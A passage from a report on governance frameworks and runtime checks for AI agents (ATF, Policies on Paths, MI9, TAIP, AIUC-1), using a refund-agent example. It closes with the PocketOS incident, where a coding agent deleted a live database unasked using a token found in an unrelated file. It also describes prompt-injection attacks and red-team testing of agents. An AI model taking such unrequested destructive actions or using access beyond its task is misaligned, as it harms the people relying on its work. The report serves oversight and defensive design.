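| Agent registration | A.9.2.1 | A.5.16, identity management |
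| Authentication | A.9.4.2 | A.8.5, secure authentication |
| Action logging | A.12.4.1 | A.8.15, logging |
| Data protection and output governance | A.18.1.4 | A.5.34, privacy and personal data |
| Access control | A.9.1.1 | A.5.15, access control |
| Incident response | A.16.1.4 | A.5.25, assessment of security events |

These mistakes do not affect the controls. But Woodruff argues that organisations build compliance evidence as they implement ATF, and a retailer that copied the table into its audit file would cite the wrong clauses.

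Some of the other links are loose. For example, CSA matches data protection to Article 10 of the AI Act, but that article mainly concerns the data used to train and test high-risk systems, so masking a customer's card number while the refund agent is running would not satisfy it.

### Criticisms and possible answers

Charles Carrington, founder of the identity security company Attribit-ID, makes the most detailed criticism of the framework. Carrington praises the maturity model but argues that behavioural monitoring detects a problem only after the agent has acted. An agent compromised by prompt injection still has a valid credential, so an identity check will not reveal the attack. Carrington would instead put agents on a closed network where all their traffic must pass through a separate checkpoint, an approach that Attribit-ID also promotes.

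The criticism applies to monitoring but is less convincing for the framework as a whole, because transaction limits and lists of permitted actions can stop an agent before it acts. Carrington's narrower objection is that CSA does not require any particular mechanism to enforce these limits. A retailer might therefore put the $200 limit only in the agent's instructions, a mistake that Invicti also warns against.

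Woodruff does not appear to have replied to Carrington, but his earlier article contains a partial answer. It points out that three of the five elements deal with what happens after prevention fails. He supports this emphasis with a proof, from forthcoming research presented by NIST's Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof is a good reason to plan for failure, but it does not apply to a program that compares $350 with $200, because that program never has to recognise a hostile prompt.

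The CSAI Foundation has also acquired Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM), a specification that could fill the gap. Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026) reports that AARM requires a conforming system to intercept actions before they happen and check them against policy. A company that adopted only ATF would not have to meet that requirement.

Carrington also objects that ATF does not cover short-lived sub-agents. A Principal agent might create dozens of them to complete parts of a task, and none would have passed through the four levels. If the refund agent created a helper to contact the payment service, the helper could have the same powers and no record. Microsoft's toolkit limits this risk by allowing a sub-agent only a subset of its parent's capabilities. According to Woodruff, the toolkit's developers have proposed adding checks on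 delegation chains to ATF.

CSA's article sets out all five promotion gates with their thresholds, so Yami is wrong that CSA did not define how an agent earns promotion. Yami's other complaint, that CSA released ATF without any working code, was fair when ATF came out.

Invicti points out that no agent framework can rule out security flaws in the software an agent uses, even if the agent itself behaves perfectly. For example, the payment service might fail to check that an order belongs to the customer requesting the refund. The agent could then pay the wrong person despite having a valid identity, staying under $200 and logging everything correctly. Invicti sells tests for such flaws, but the retailer would need to test the payment service whether or not it used Invicti's.

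## Research designs that turn organisational duties into checks on each action

The Agentic Trust Framework's promotion gates depend on an agent's past record, and the framework leaves each organisation to decide how to enforce limits on the agent's next action. Researchers have proposed more detailed designs for enforcing such limits. Policies on Paths checks a proposed action against the steps an agent has already taken. MI9 adds monitoring and graded responses. Trustworthy AI Posture tests whether a company's controls work and reports the result to its board.

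### Policies on Paths: rules that depend on earlier steps

Suppose the refund agent may read customer records and may email couriers about missing parcels. Each action is acceptable on its own, but an email sent just after the agent has read a customer's full record could disclose personal data. Ordinary access control misses this because it checks each action separately. The agent needs both actions to do its job, so the retailer can't solve the problem by banning one.

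Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that cover such sequences. They define a path as the ordered list of steps an agent has taken on a task, with the type, input and output of each step. In simplified notation, a policy is a function

π(A, P, s, Σ) → [0, 1]

with four inputs:

- **A** is the agent, including its registered purpose and owner.
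- **P** is the path so far.
- **s** is the proposed next action and its input. It has no output yet.
- **Σ** is a set of facts about all the company's agents, such as which of them have read restricted data.

The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. The same inputs must give the same result so that an auditor can reproduce any decision.

One of the paper's example policies scores messages to outsiders by taking the highest sensitivity grade among the data the agent has read so far and dividing it by the maximum grade. Suppose the retailer grades an order's delivery status as 1 and a full customer record as 4, the maximum.

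| Proposed action | Most sensitive data already read | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the delivery status | None | 0 |
| Email the courier | 1 | 0.25 |
| Read the full customer record | 1 | 0 |
| Email the courier again | 4 | 1 |

If the retailer blocks anything above 0.5, the agent may send the first email but not the second, even if the two are identical. The rule depends on what the agent has read, not on what the email contains, so it will block some harmless messages.

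Access control is a special case of this function that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. A written instruction to the agent does not count as a policy, because it cannot block an action.

A separate program, the policy engine, evaluates every relevant policy before the agent acts. It combines the scores into the probability that the action violates at least one policy:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

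The engine then lets the action through, pauses it (for example, to ask for a person's approval) or blocks it and ends the task. The formula treats violations as independent, although several policies may flag the same email for the same reason. If ten policies each score an action at 0.1, the combined score is 0.65, so the engine might block the action even though each score is low. Kaptein and colleagues list this as an open problem.

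They also want each company to set a risk budget, the number of violations it will tolerate across all its agents, and to get as much useful work done as possible within it. This requires scores that are real probabilities. Current scores only rank concerns by seriousness, because nobody has enough records of agents' actions, labelled as violations or not, to calibrate them.

The paper reports no experiment. It describes software from Kyvvu, a company where at least two of the authors work, but gives no results from it. The closest evidence comes from *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which tests a similar design in 50 simulated runs of a purchasing agent. The agent never broke a hard limit when the rules were exact, and violations rose as Besanson added errors to the rules or their enforcement. This is a useful check of the design, but the absence of violations under exact rules is expected, since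 a program that always enforces a correct rule will record no violations of it.

### MI9: six mechanisms around an agent

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes six mechanisms and covers more of an agent's operation, including what happens after a check fails. Its four authors worked in the model risk team at Barclays, a British bank, and one was also at Columbia University.

| Mechanism | What it does | Example for the refund agent |
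|---|---|---|
| Agency-Risk Index | Scores the agent's autonomy, adaptability and continuity to decide how closely to monitor it | A score of 0.31 puts it in the second of four tiers |
| Agentic Telemetry Schema | Records plans, changes of goal and messages between agents, as well as tool calls | A record that the agent planned a refund, read the order and requested payment |
| Continuous Authorization Monitoring | Reconsiders permissions when the agent's goal or behaviour changes | Payment access ends if the agent starts changing account settings |
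| Conformance Engine | Checks the order and timing of events | A payment above $200 needs a manager's approval |
| Drift detection | Compares current behaviour with past behaviour under the same goal | An alert when the agent starts paying a much larger share of requests |
| Graduated containment | Monitors more closely, blocks new plans, removes tools, or isolates the agent with simulated tools | The agent can still read orders but cannot pay |

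The Agency-Risk Index has 12 criteria, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity. Each is scored from 0 to 3, and the index is the total divided by 36. If the refund agent scored 5 for autonomy, 2 for adaptability and 4 for continuity, its index would be 11/36, or 0.31.

The index determines how many of MI9's mechanisms are active but, like CoSAI's autonomy levels, does not measure how much harm a mistake could do. Wang and colleagues suggest considering financial exposure when choosing how to contain an agent, but the index does not include it. The retailer would therefore be wise to monitor the refund agent more closely than its tier requires.

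The conformance engine is the part closest to Policies on Paths. It uses finite-state machines, which are simple programs that track progress through a sequence of events. In the paper's example, a request for a bank transfer moves the machine from "idle" to "pending approval". If a manager does not approve the transfer within 60 seconds, the machine can report a violation.

Wang and colleagues do not specify whether the transfer waits during those 60 seconds. This matters more for the refund agent than the alert, because a payment is hard to recover once it has been sent. The retailer would also need a much longer time limit, since a manager may be busy when the agent asks for $350.

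### What the MI9 evaluation measured

The researchers tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, mostly set in the drug industry, finance, chip manufacturing and law. Nothing was wrong in 362 of them. They compared MI9 with two existing monitoring tools, OpenTelemetry and LangSmith, each paired with a program that evaluates rules.

| Measure | MI9 | OpenTelemetry | LangSmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 99.8% | 94.0% | 68.5% |
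| Types of violation detected | 94.4% | 84.4% | 60.5% |
| Detections with a full account of the cause | 82.2% | 44.8% | 34.8% |
| Violations with an earlier warning | 67.2% | 34.1% | 10.7% |
| Attempted violations blocked | 57.8% | 11.6% | 2.0% |
| False alarms as a share of detections | 0.012% | 0.024% | 0% |

For the retailer, the share of attempts blocked matters most, because detecting a fraudulent refund is worth much less than blocking it. MI9 detected almost every violation but blocked only 58% of attempts.

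These results are weak evidence about real agents. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs for each framework and judged the results, so the figures partly reflect a language model's predictions of how each framework would perform. The mix of scenarios also fits MI9's purpose poorly. Only nine involved privilege escalation, in which an agent gains access it should not have, although this is one of the main risks MI9 addresses. Another 111 involved data poisoning, but harms from data are outside MI9's stated scope.

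The false alarm rate is also easy to misread. It is the share of detections that were false, so it does not show how often MI9 would interrupt legitimate work, such as an honest customer's refund. If the published rate is an average across scenarios, a single false alarm in the experiment could account for MI9's figure, so its apparent advantage over OpenTelemetry on this measure means little. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 still needs testing in live systems.

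### Trustworthy AI Posture: from a board's claim to seven tests

The review *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) reports that most research on monitoring agents offers local safeguards without connecting them to requirements and audit evidence. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) try to make that connection. They borrow "posture" from cyber security, where it means a regularly updated picture of how well an organisation's controls work.

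TAIP is a form of continuous assurance. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) defines this as a recurring process that collects evidence on whether an agent is ready for use, detects problems and informs the person responsible. For instance, the retailer might submit a fake $350 refund request every day and check that the payment waits for approval.

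Lupo and colleagues illustrate TAIP with FairOrg, a fictitious Australian firm with 2,000 staff. The firm is trying out Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, and has built an agent called PolicyHelper. Guided by a voluntary Australian standard, the board claims that both systems "maintain data protection and adversarial resistance throughout their lifecycle". The next table shows how the firm turns that claim into tests.

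| Step | At FairOrg | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Make a claim | The systems protect data and resist attacks | Board |
| Divide the system into components | The documents PolicyHelper can read, and its interaction with users | Operations |
| Identify objectives and risks | Leaks of sensitive files; prompt injection and misuse | Governance, risk and compliance staff |
| Set weights and pass marks | 60% for data, 40% for interaction, and a pass mark of 80% for each | Governance, risk and compliance staff |
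| Choose tests and sources of evidence | Seven tests that use Microsoft's security tools | Audit and operations |
| Run the tests and calculate scores | Scores for both components and the whole system | Audit |
| Judge the overall result | A minimum of 80% | Board |

Auditors help to choose the tests, so a firm that wants an independent opinion would need somebody else to review that choice.

The seven tests produce these illustrative scores.

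| Component | Test | Weight in component | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Files carry sensitivity labels | 35% | 0.78 |
| Data | Copilot cannot summarise sensitive files | 35% | 0.85 |
| Data | The log captures every interaction | 20% | 0.95 |
| Data | Controls on unapproved AI tools are active | 10% | 0.90 |
| Interaction | PolicyHelper resists simulated attacks | 50% | 0.70 |
| Interaction | Protection against abusive prompts is active | 30% | 0.80 |
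| Interaction | Users need multi-factor authentication and an approved device | 20% | 0.90 |

The data component passes with a score of 0.85, but the interaction component fails with 0.77, mainly because three of ten simulated attacks succeeded. The overall score of 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.77, or 81.8%, is above the board's minimum. FairOrg therefore rates its claim "Green with Exceptions" and must repair the failed component.

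That rating is too generous. The board claimed that its systems resist attacks, but the tests showed that PolicyHelper doesn't resist them well enough. Attackers could succeed 39% of the time before the overall score fell below 80%, if the other scores stayed the same. Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that averages can hide failures and reply that each failure stays on record. But a director with 20 such reports to read may look only at the colour.

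*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) instead proposes making each essential condition a separate requirement when deciding what an agent may do, so that good data labels cannot make up for poor resistance to attack. Lupo and colleagues apply the same principle when they rate their own framework, TAIP, and 13 others. Only TAIP reached the level they consider necessary for continuous assurance. They designed the rating scale and acknowledge that it could favour TAIP.

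TAIP also does less at runtime than Policies on Paths. Microsoft's tools do the blocking at FairOrg, and TAIP measures how well they work. A company could use both designs, with a policy engine to hold large refunds and TAIP to show the board how reliably the engine holds them.

### Who answers for a wrong rule

All three designs separate the people who write a rule from the software that applies it. They are less clear about who is responsible for a badly written rule.

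| Design | Who writes the rule | Who runs the check | Who answers if the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies on Paths | Compliance officers, using templates | A policy engine outside the agent | Nobody named |
| MI9 | Policy teams | Monitoring software, with staff to review serious cases | Nobody named |
| TAIP | The board makes the claim; risk staff set the pass marks | Testing tools and a scoring program | Management, for the claim and the minimum overall score; nobody named for a faulty test |

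Besanson warns that a rule that misses some harmful actions produces a system "auditable against the wrong specification". The logs would show perfect compliance while the harm continued. Besanson leaves it to the organisation that deploys the agent to interpret legal duties correctly.

An example in the documentation for Kyvvu's software, the reference implementation of Policies on Paths, shows how easily a rule can go wrong. The rule should require a person's approval before an agent that has read both customer and product data sends a message. The software allows an action when a rule's conditions are true, so an author who lists the signs of a dangerous action has to reverse the result. The documentation warns that leaving out this step is a common mistake, but the example appears to leave it out too. As written, the rule would allow the unapproved message and block everything else, including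 an approved message.

The retailer would notice that error quickly, because the agent could do almost nothing. A misspelt name for the customer database would be harder to find, because the rule would never apply. Before turning on any rule, the retailer should test it with at least one action the rule ought to allow and one it ought to block. The retailer could also make the head of refunds accountable for what the rule is supposed to achieve, and the lead engineer for whether the code achieves it.

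### What the checks cost

Simple checks cause almost no delay. Kyvvu aims to complete 95% of checks within half a millisecond when there are ten rules and 20 earlier steps. The prototype in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) takes less than a millisecond per decision. Besanson estimates that a strong language model takes tens of seconds to choose each step. A check that uses another language model is much slower than a simple check, and it may give different answers to the same question. Human approval can take the longest, especially when no staff are at work.

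False alarms are probably a bigger problem for the retailer. If 196 of its 200 daily requests are honest and the checks wrongly hold 1% of them, about two customers a day, or 700 a year, will wait for money they are owed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring these errors separately from correct refusals. It also recommends a target range for how often the system refers actions to people, since too few referrals may leave risky actions unreviewed and too many exhaust the reviewers. Kaptein and colleagues suggest running each new rule without enforcement at first, so staff can see what it would have blocked.

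The checks also depend on complete records. MI9 needs a software adapter for each type of agent, and some agents reveal their actions but not their plans or changes of goal. Records that arrive late can hide a violation, and they may also cause false alarms, although Wang and colleagues argue that they never do. In their bank transfer example, if a manager approves in 30 seconds but the record arrives after two minutes, the machine will have no record of the approval by the deadline and could report a violation.

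Kyvvu's software sends its log when a task ends, and if the logging server fails, the software records the error and continues. An auditor should therefore compare the agent's log with the payment company's. The log also needs protection, because it may contain the personal data that the rules are meant to protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping the decisions widely available for audit and restricting access to the content.

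The retailer also has to decide what happens when the policy engine is unavailable. Kaptein and colleagues advise blocking all actions if regulations require the checks. By default, Kyvvu allows every action if no rules have loaded, so a company that relies on the software for payments should change that setting before launch.

Rules and agents both need maintenance, which is easy to neglect. Levy and Berger describe an agent built in the legal department of a large aerospace company. When somebody asked how the company would know if the agent stopped working properly, and who would be alerted, nobody knew. They recommend checking regularly that every agent has a valid owner, and treating an agent without one as not ready for use. Their prototype reached the expected conclusion in all six test scenarios, but the researchers wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers.

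The same check would be useful for rules. Besanson requires each rule to state its source, type, condition, point of enforcement and response, but not its owner. The retailer could add an owner and a review date to each rule, and have the owner also review it whenever the refund policy changes.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) addresses the problem of test results becoming outdated after a change to the model, prompt or tools. Approvals can become outdated too. According to *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026), an agent can follow every rule while relying on an approval that no longer fits the case. For example, a manager might approve a $350 refund for two items before the customer decides to keep one. A rule that checks only for an earlier approval would still allow the full refund. The retailer could prevent this by linking each approval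 to the exact amount and items, and requiring a new one if either changes.

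## AIUC-1: one certificate for an agent and the organisation behind it

Runtime checks can stop a wrong refund, but a business customer cannot easily confirm that a supplier has them or that they work. AIUC-1 is a private standard for certifying a particular AI agent, based on an audit of the supplier's controls and tests of the agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a review by Zeltser, a security executive.

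An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the management system around an agent, so Zeltser advises buyers to check whether a supplier holds both that certificate and AIUC-1. Schellman, a firm that sells audits for both, also presents them as complementary.

### Six domains and 51 requirements

AIUC's *Response to Consultation* reproduces the 15 July 2026 release of AIUC-1, which has 51 requirements in force. AIUC submitted the response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

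| Domain | Requirements | Main areas | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Data | Limit the agent to the records it needs (A003) |
| Security | 10 | Security | Test its resistance to prompt injection (B001) |
| Safety | 12 | Models, operations | Test whether it strays into legal advice (C011) |
| Reliability | 4 | Models, security | Block payments beyond its authority (D003) |
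| Accountability | 15 | Governance, operations | Name who approves a change of model (E004) |
| Society | 2 | Models | Obtain the model provider's tests for cyber misuse (F001) |

Each requirement contains one or more controls, 184 in all. AIUC marks 118 of them "should" and 66 "may". The "should" controls appear to be mandatory, because AIUC describes one "may" control, on human approval, as supplemental. If so, 64% of the controls are mandatory.

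A company may not have to meet all 51 requirements. Which ones apply depends on the agent's capabilities, architecture and setting, and AIUC describes at least five as optional. Two of those five concern human oversight: flagging high-risk outputs for a person to review, and letting users pause or stop the system. Human approval of sensitive tool calls is also optional, as a "may" control. The retailer could apparently let its agent pay $5,000 without human approval and still qualify, as long as it enforced some cap on transactions.

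### What AIUC added for coding agents

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The January 2026 version had 49 requirements, which LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists as "controls". The two later additions deal mainly with agents that write software.

The first, A008, covers passwords, access keys and other secrets. Companies should scan users' messages for them, keep them out of the code an agent generates, and store them securely. The second, B010, covers the quality of that code. For example, an agent should use established login software instead of writing its own, and should not add software packages with known risks. AIUC suggests checking that any package the agent proposes exists, since a model can make up a plausible name.

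B010 matters little to the refund agent, which writes no code. A008 is more useful because the agent needs a payment credential. AIUC suggests, among other measures, fetching a credential only when the agent calls the tool and keeping it out of the text the model reads, so that a fraudster could not persuade the model to reveal it. Neither addition limits the commands a coding agent may run, which fall under the general requirements on tool calls and unauthorised actions.

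### From scope to certificate

Certification has six steps:

1. The company identifies the agent it wants to certify, which determines the requirements that apply.
2. An outside auditor, whom AIUC has accredited, reviews the company's legal, operational and technical controls. This happens once a year.
3. AIUC tests the agent with hostile and difficult inputs.
4. AIUC reviews the results of both and issues the certificate.
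5. AIUC tests the agent again every quarter until the next annual audit.
6. The company can use its certificate to obtain insurance for the agent from AIUC.

Setting the scope is the easiest step to get wrong. Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows to include. The retailer might certify the part of its system that talks to customers and leave out the payment tool. AIUC proposed a definition of an agent for the Financial Stability Board's glossary, but the July text of its standard does not include one.

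The fourth step also differs from older schemes. The unofficial wiki page *AIUC-1* points out that under ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, the auditing body issues the result directly. Under AIUC-1, the auditor collects evidence and writes a report, but AIUC makes the certification decision. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results as well.

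### A requirement met with documents

To meet requirement E004, a company must list the changes to its AI system that need formal approval, name an accountable lead for each, and record every approval with supporting evidence. The retailer might write the following list.

| Change | Accountable lead | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | Head of refunds | Results on past refund requests |
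| New standing instructions | Lead engineer | Comparison of decisions before and after |
| A higher payment limit | Finance director | Fraud losses at the current limit |

An auditor can check E004 without running the agent, by picking a change from the software's history and looking for the matching approval, but the signature doesn't show that the lead read the evidence. The requirement is more specific than clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, which doesn't specify any duty for a particular AI system.

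AIUC also suggests requiring approval when a change moves test performance by 10%, but this threshold could miss a serious decline. If the share of simulated attacks that the refund agent resists fell from 95% to 87%, the drop would be under 10%, even though the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 5% to 13%.

### A requirement met only by testing the agent

Under D004, outside experts must test the agent's tool calls at least every three months, because documents cannot show how an agent will respond to a hostile message. The experts try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond its role.

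AIUC uses an unauthorised refund as its example. The company behind the agent shows the tester which tools the agent may call, its transaction limits and its log of past calls. The tester then tries to get round the limits. The report records the pass criteria, faults, repairs, retest and remaining risk. The company, not the tester, decides whether that risk is acceptable.

At the retailer, a tester might pose as a customer and write that a manager has already approved a $900 refund. If the agent requests the payment and a separate program blocks it, the control has worked even though the message fooled the model. The report should record both the block and the model's error, because the same trick might succeed with a $190 refund, which no program would block.

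D004 sets no minimum number of attempts and no pass mark, so two certified agents may have undergone quite different amounts of testing. CFO Dive reports that more than 900 tests of an agent from the accounting firm KPMG found no critical or major vulnerabilities. Those tests covered several subjects, including false statements, content safety and prompt injection. Even if all 900 had been independent attempts at a fraudulent refund and every one had failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate would still be about one in 300.

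### Who supplies the evidence

AIUC does not say which department should produce each item. The table gives one reasonable division.

| Evidence | Requirements | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Data policies and a review of applicable laws | A001, A002, E012 | Organisational function |
| Approvals of changes | E004 | Organisational function, using test results from the model function |
| Tests before release, and configured payment limits | C002, D003 | Model function |
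| Activity logs and plans for failures | E015, E001–E003 | Operational function |
| Outside tests of tool calls | D004 | External testers; the model function gives access and makes repairs |
| Tests for cyber and weapons misuse | F001, F002 | Model provider |

For investigating incidents, AIUC prefers records of an agent's actions over the model's written reasoning, which, as IMDA also warns, may not reflect how the model reached its decision. CoSAI, by contrast, includes reasoning in its evidence for more autonomous agents. A log of the refund request, the payment call and the approval would let the retailer reconstruct a wrong payment without relying on the agent's explanation.

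The three failure plans cover privacy and security breaches, outputs that seriously harm customers, and false statements that cost customers substantial sums. If the agent pays $180 to someone who tells a plausible but false story, the retailer bears the loss, and none of the three plans clearly applies. The retailer would need a fourth plan with its own owner.

AIUC-1 also does little to divide duties between companies. A document separating the platform's security duties from the deployer's is only a "may" control within an optional requirement. If the retailer bought a certified refund agent, the certificate might therefore not specify who must set the $200 limit. AIUC warns that a provider's certificate does not show that a customer has configured the product safely, and that outside assurance does not transfer accountability.

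### Who holds a certificate

According to *AIUC-1*, certified companies include UiPath, which sells automation software; Intercom, for its customer-service agent Fin; and the voice company ElevenLabs. UiPath's assessment covered more than 2,000 risk scenarios. CFO Dive also lists the coding companies Lovable and Cursor. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the financial software company BlackLine received certification in November 2026.

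Several of these companies advertise being first in their field. ElevenLabs was the first in voice AI, KPMG the first of the four largest accounting firms, and BlackLine, by its own description, the first "agentic financial operations platform". Being first shows that a company adopted the standard early, but not how well its agent did in the tests.

Certified companies can also appear in the STAR registry under an arrangement that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced on 30 June. A listing makes it easier to confirm that a certificate exists, but a buyer still needs the scope and test results to judge whether the certificate covers the agent on offer.

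### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the related insurance. Zeltser considers these incentives the most serious concern, and cites Zack Korman's argument that they create conflicts of interest at every step. For Zeltser, the closest parallel is credit rating, where companies pay the agencies that assess them. Those fees helped inflate ratings before the 2008 crash.

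Vendors also choose their own auditors, which gives an auditor that wants repeat business a reason to be less thorough. Zeltser has seen this problem with SOC 2.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear losses on certified agents. Neely (2026) goes further in *AIUC $40m*, arguing that "the premium becomes the audit" because an insurer has to price failures such as data leaks.

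This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the policies. AIUC loses nothing directly when a certified agent without its insurance fails, or when a policy excludes the loss. Insurance also gives AIUC little reason to care about harms that rarely lead to claims. If the refund agent wrongly refused 1,000 honest customers $30 each, few would sue, although together they would have lost $30,000. Neely sensibly suggests asking who insures an agent and what the policy excludes.

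The other defence is that outsiders take part. Schellman, which was the first accredited auditor and earns money from the audits, describes AIUC-1 as the work of a consortium of more than 60 enterprise security leaders. Such a group can improve the requirements, but its involvement does not make the testing independent. Its members may also have their own interests. ElevenLabs, for example, contributed to the standard and holds a certificate.

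More auditors have since joined. Coalfire (2026) received provisional accreditation in May, and Sensiba (2026) received full accreditation in November. This gives companies more choice, but it may also encourage auditors to compete by being lenient.

A partnership with the AICPA, the US accountants' body that governs SOC 2, may do more for the scheme's credibility. Bramwell (2026) reported the partnership in October in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, and *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the joint offering as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. A buyer should still ask whether anyone outside AIUC reviews its tests and certification decisions.

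AIUC discloses its commercial interest and accepts that certificates should not replace a buyer's own judgement. It also warns that reliance on a few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence". That risk applies to AIUC too, because every certified agent might be vulnerable to a type of attack that its tests missed.

### What the certificate means after a model change

If the retailer replaces the model inside its certified refund agent, some of the old evidence remains useful. The data policies and named owners are the same, and a program that blocks payments above $200 works with any model. But the results on prompt injection, false statements and tool calls come from a system the retailer no longer uses.

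AIUC-1 deals with this partly through internal controls. E004 requires approval for the choice of a new model, and C002 requires the company to test such a change before deployment. None of the 51 requirements calls for an immediate outside test. If the retailer changed the model the day after a quarterly test, an agent receiving 200 requests a day could handle about 18,000 before the next outside test.

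In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC lists changes that should prompt reassessment, including a new model or model version and changes to instructions, tools and payment authority. It prefers to repeat only the affected checks if the company can show that the rest of the system is unchanged. This is more practical than the full reset that RuleMesh describes for the Agentic Trust Framework, but it is hard to decide what a new model leaves unaffected. The retailer could keep its review of data policies, but should repeat every test that depends on the model's behaviour.

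A change that the model provider makes on its own servers is harder to catch, because nobody at the retailer has chosen a new model and E004 may never apply. AIUC-1 requires checks on model suppliers, but the listed criteria do not include advance notice of changes, so the retailer still needs a contract term requiring it. A business customer should ask which model version AIUC last tested, when, and whether the agent still uses it.

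## A deleted company database: who was responsible under each framework

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car rental businesses. PocketOS used the agent in Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Railway hosted the database. Nobody attacked the system, so the incident can be used to compare how the frameworks divide responsibility for an ordinary mistake.

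The fullest accounts come from PocketOS and Railway, which both have reasons to defend themselves. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account about 30 hours after the deletion, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after the company had recovered the data. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reported that neither Anthropic nor Cursor had made a public statement, so most of the evidence about how Cursor and the model behaved comes from Crane.

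### Nine seconds

Crane describes the following sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the software that customers do not use, when it found a mismatched login credential.
2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage on Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that lets one program give commands to another, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
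4. It used the token to send Railway a single deletion request. Railway's system obeyed immediately, without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the live database, and the backups in the same volume disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This explanation may be true, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from its training and the current conversation, and that agents can also try to please the user.

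The agent also quoted a standing rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code. The deletion was a request to Railway, not a git command, so software that enforced the rule word for word would have allowed it. Crane nevertheless treats the rule as a safeguard that failed.

### What PocketOS recovered

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and some of the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. According to The Deep Dive, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepped in on Sunday evening and restored the data within an hour.

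Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS has all its data back, while The Deep Dive reports that a three-month gap remains. That gap matches the old backup PocketOS was using before Railway recovered its data, so The Deep Dive may have combined an early account with a later one. Railway's report of a full recovery is more likely to be right, although Railway has an interest in saying so.

The agent also did less damage to the backups than Crane first believed. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, but that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" for every customer at another site. Railway recovered the data from those copies. However, PocketOS could not see or test them, so they gave it little assurance, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

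### The credential and the owner of Cursor

*The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) wrongly describes the credential as an AWS key, which would involve Amazon's cloud business. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about several things, but both describe it as a Railway token. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services.

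Anysphere developed Cursor, and Anthropic supplied only the model. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) incorrectly reports that Anthropic operates Cursor. SpaceX has since bought Cursor for $60 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *SpaceX Completes Acquisition of Cursor, Advancing AI Compute Strategy*. SpaceX obtained an option to buy in April 2026, but the purchase took effect only on 14 August, according to a regulatory filing cited in Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026).

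Both errors would change who was responsible. The first replaces Railway with a company that had no part in the deletion, and the second treats the model's supplier and the agent's supplier as the same company.

### Whom each company blamed

Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and leaves the model's responsibility for a later post. He says Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive actions, yet the agent destroyed live data. He considers Railway's failures arguably worse because they affect every customer. In his view, Railway's tokens grant too much access, and it deletes data without confirmation and keeps backups in the same place as the original data. He adds that Railway was promoting a way to connect AI agents to its platform the day before the incident.

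Crane argues that Railway never warned him that a token for managing domains could also delete a database. He does not blame PocketOS for leaving the token in a file.

Railway accepts some of this. Cooper first replied to Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's API, which programs use to send it commands, lacked the undo that its dashboard offered, and that the easiest way to create a token gave the token more access than the job needed. But he partly blames the agent, which treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

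The two accounts conflict on whether PocketOS could have created a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that a customer can limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment, and that PocketOS's token covered its whole account.

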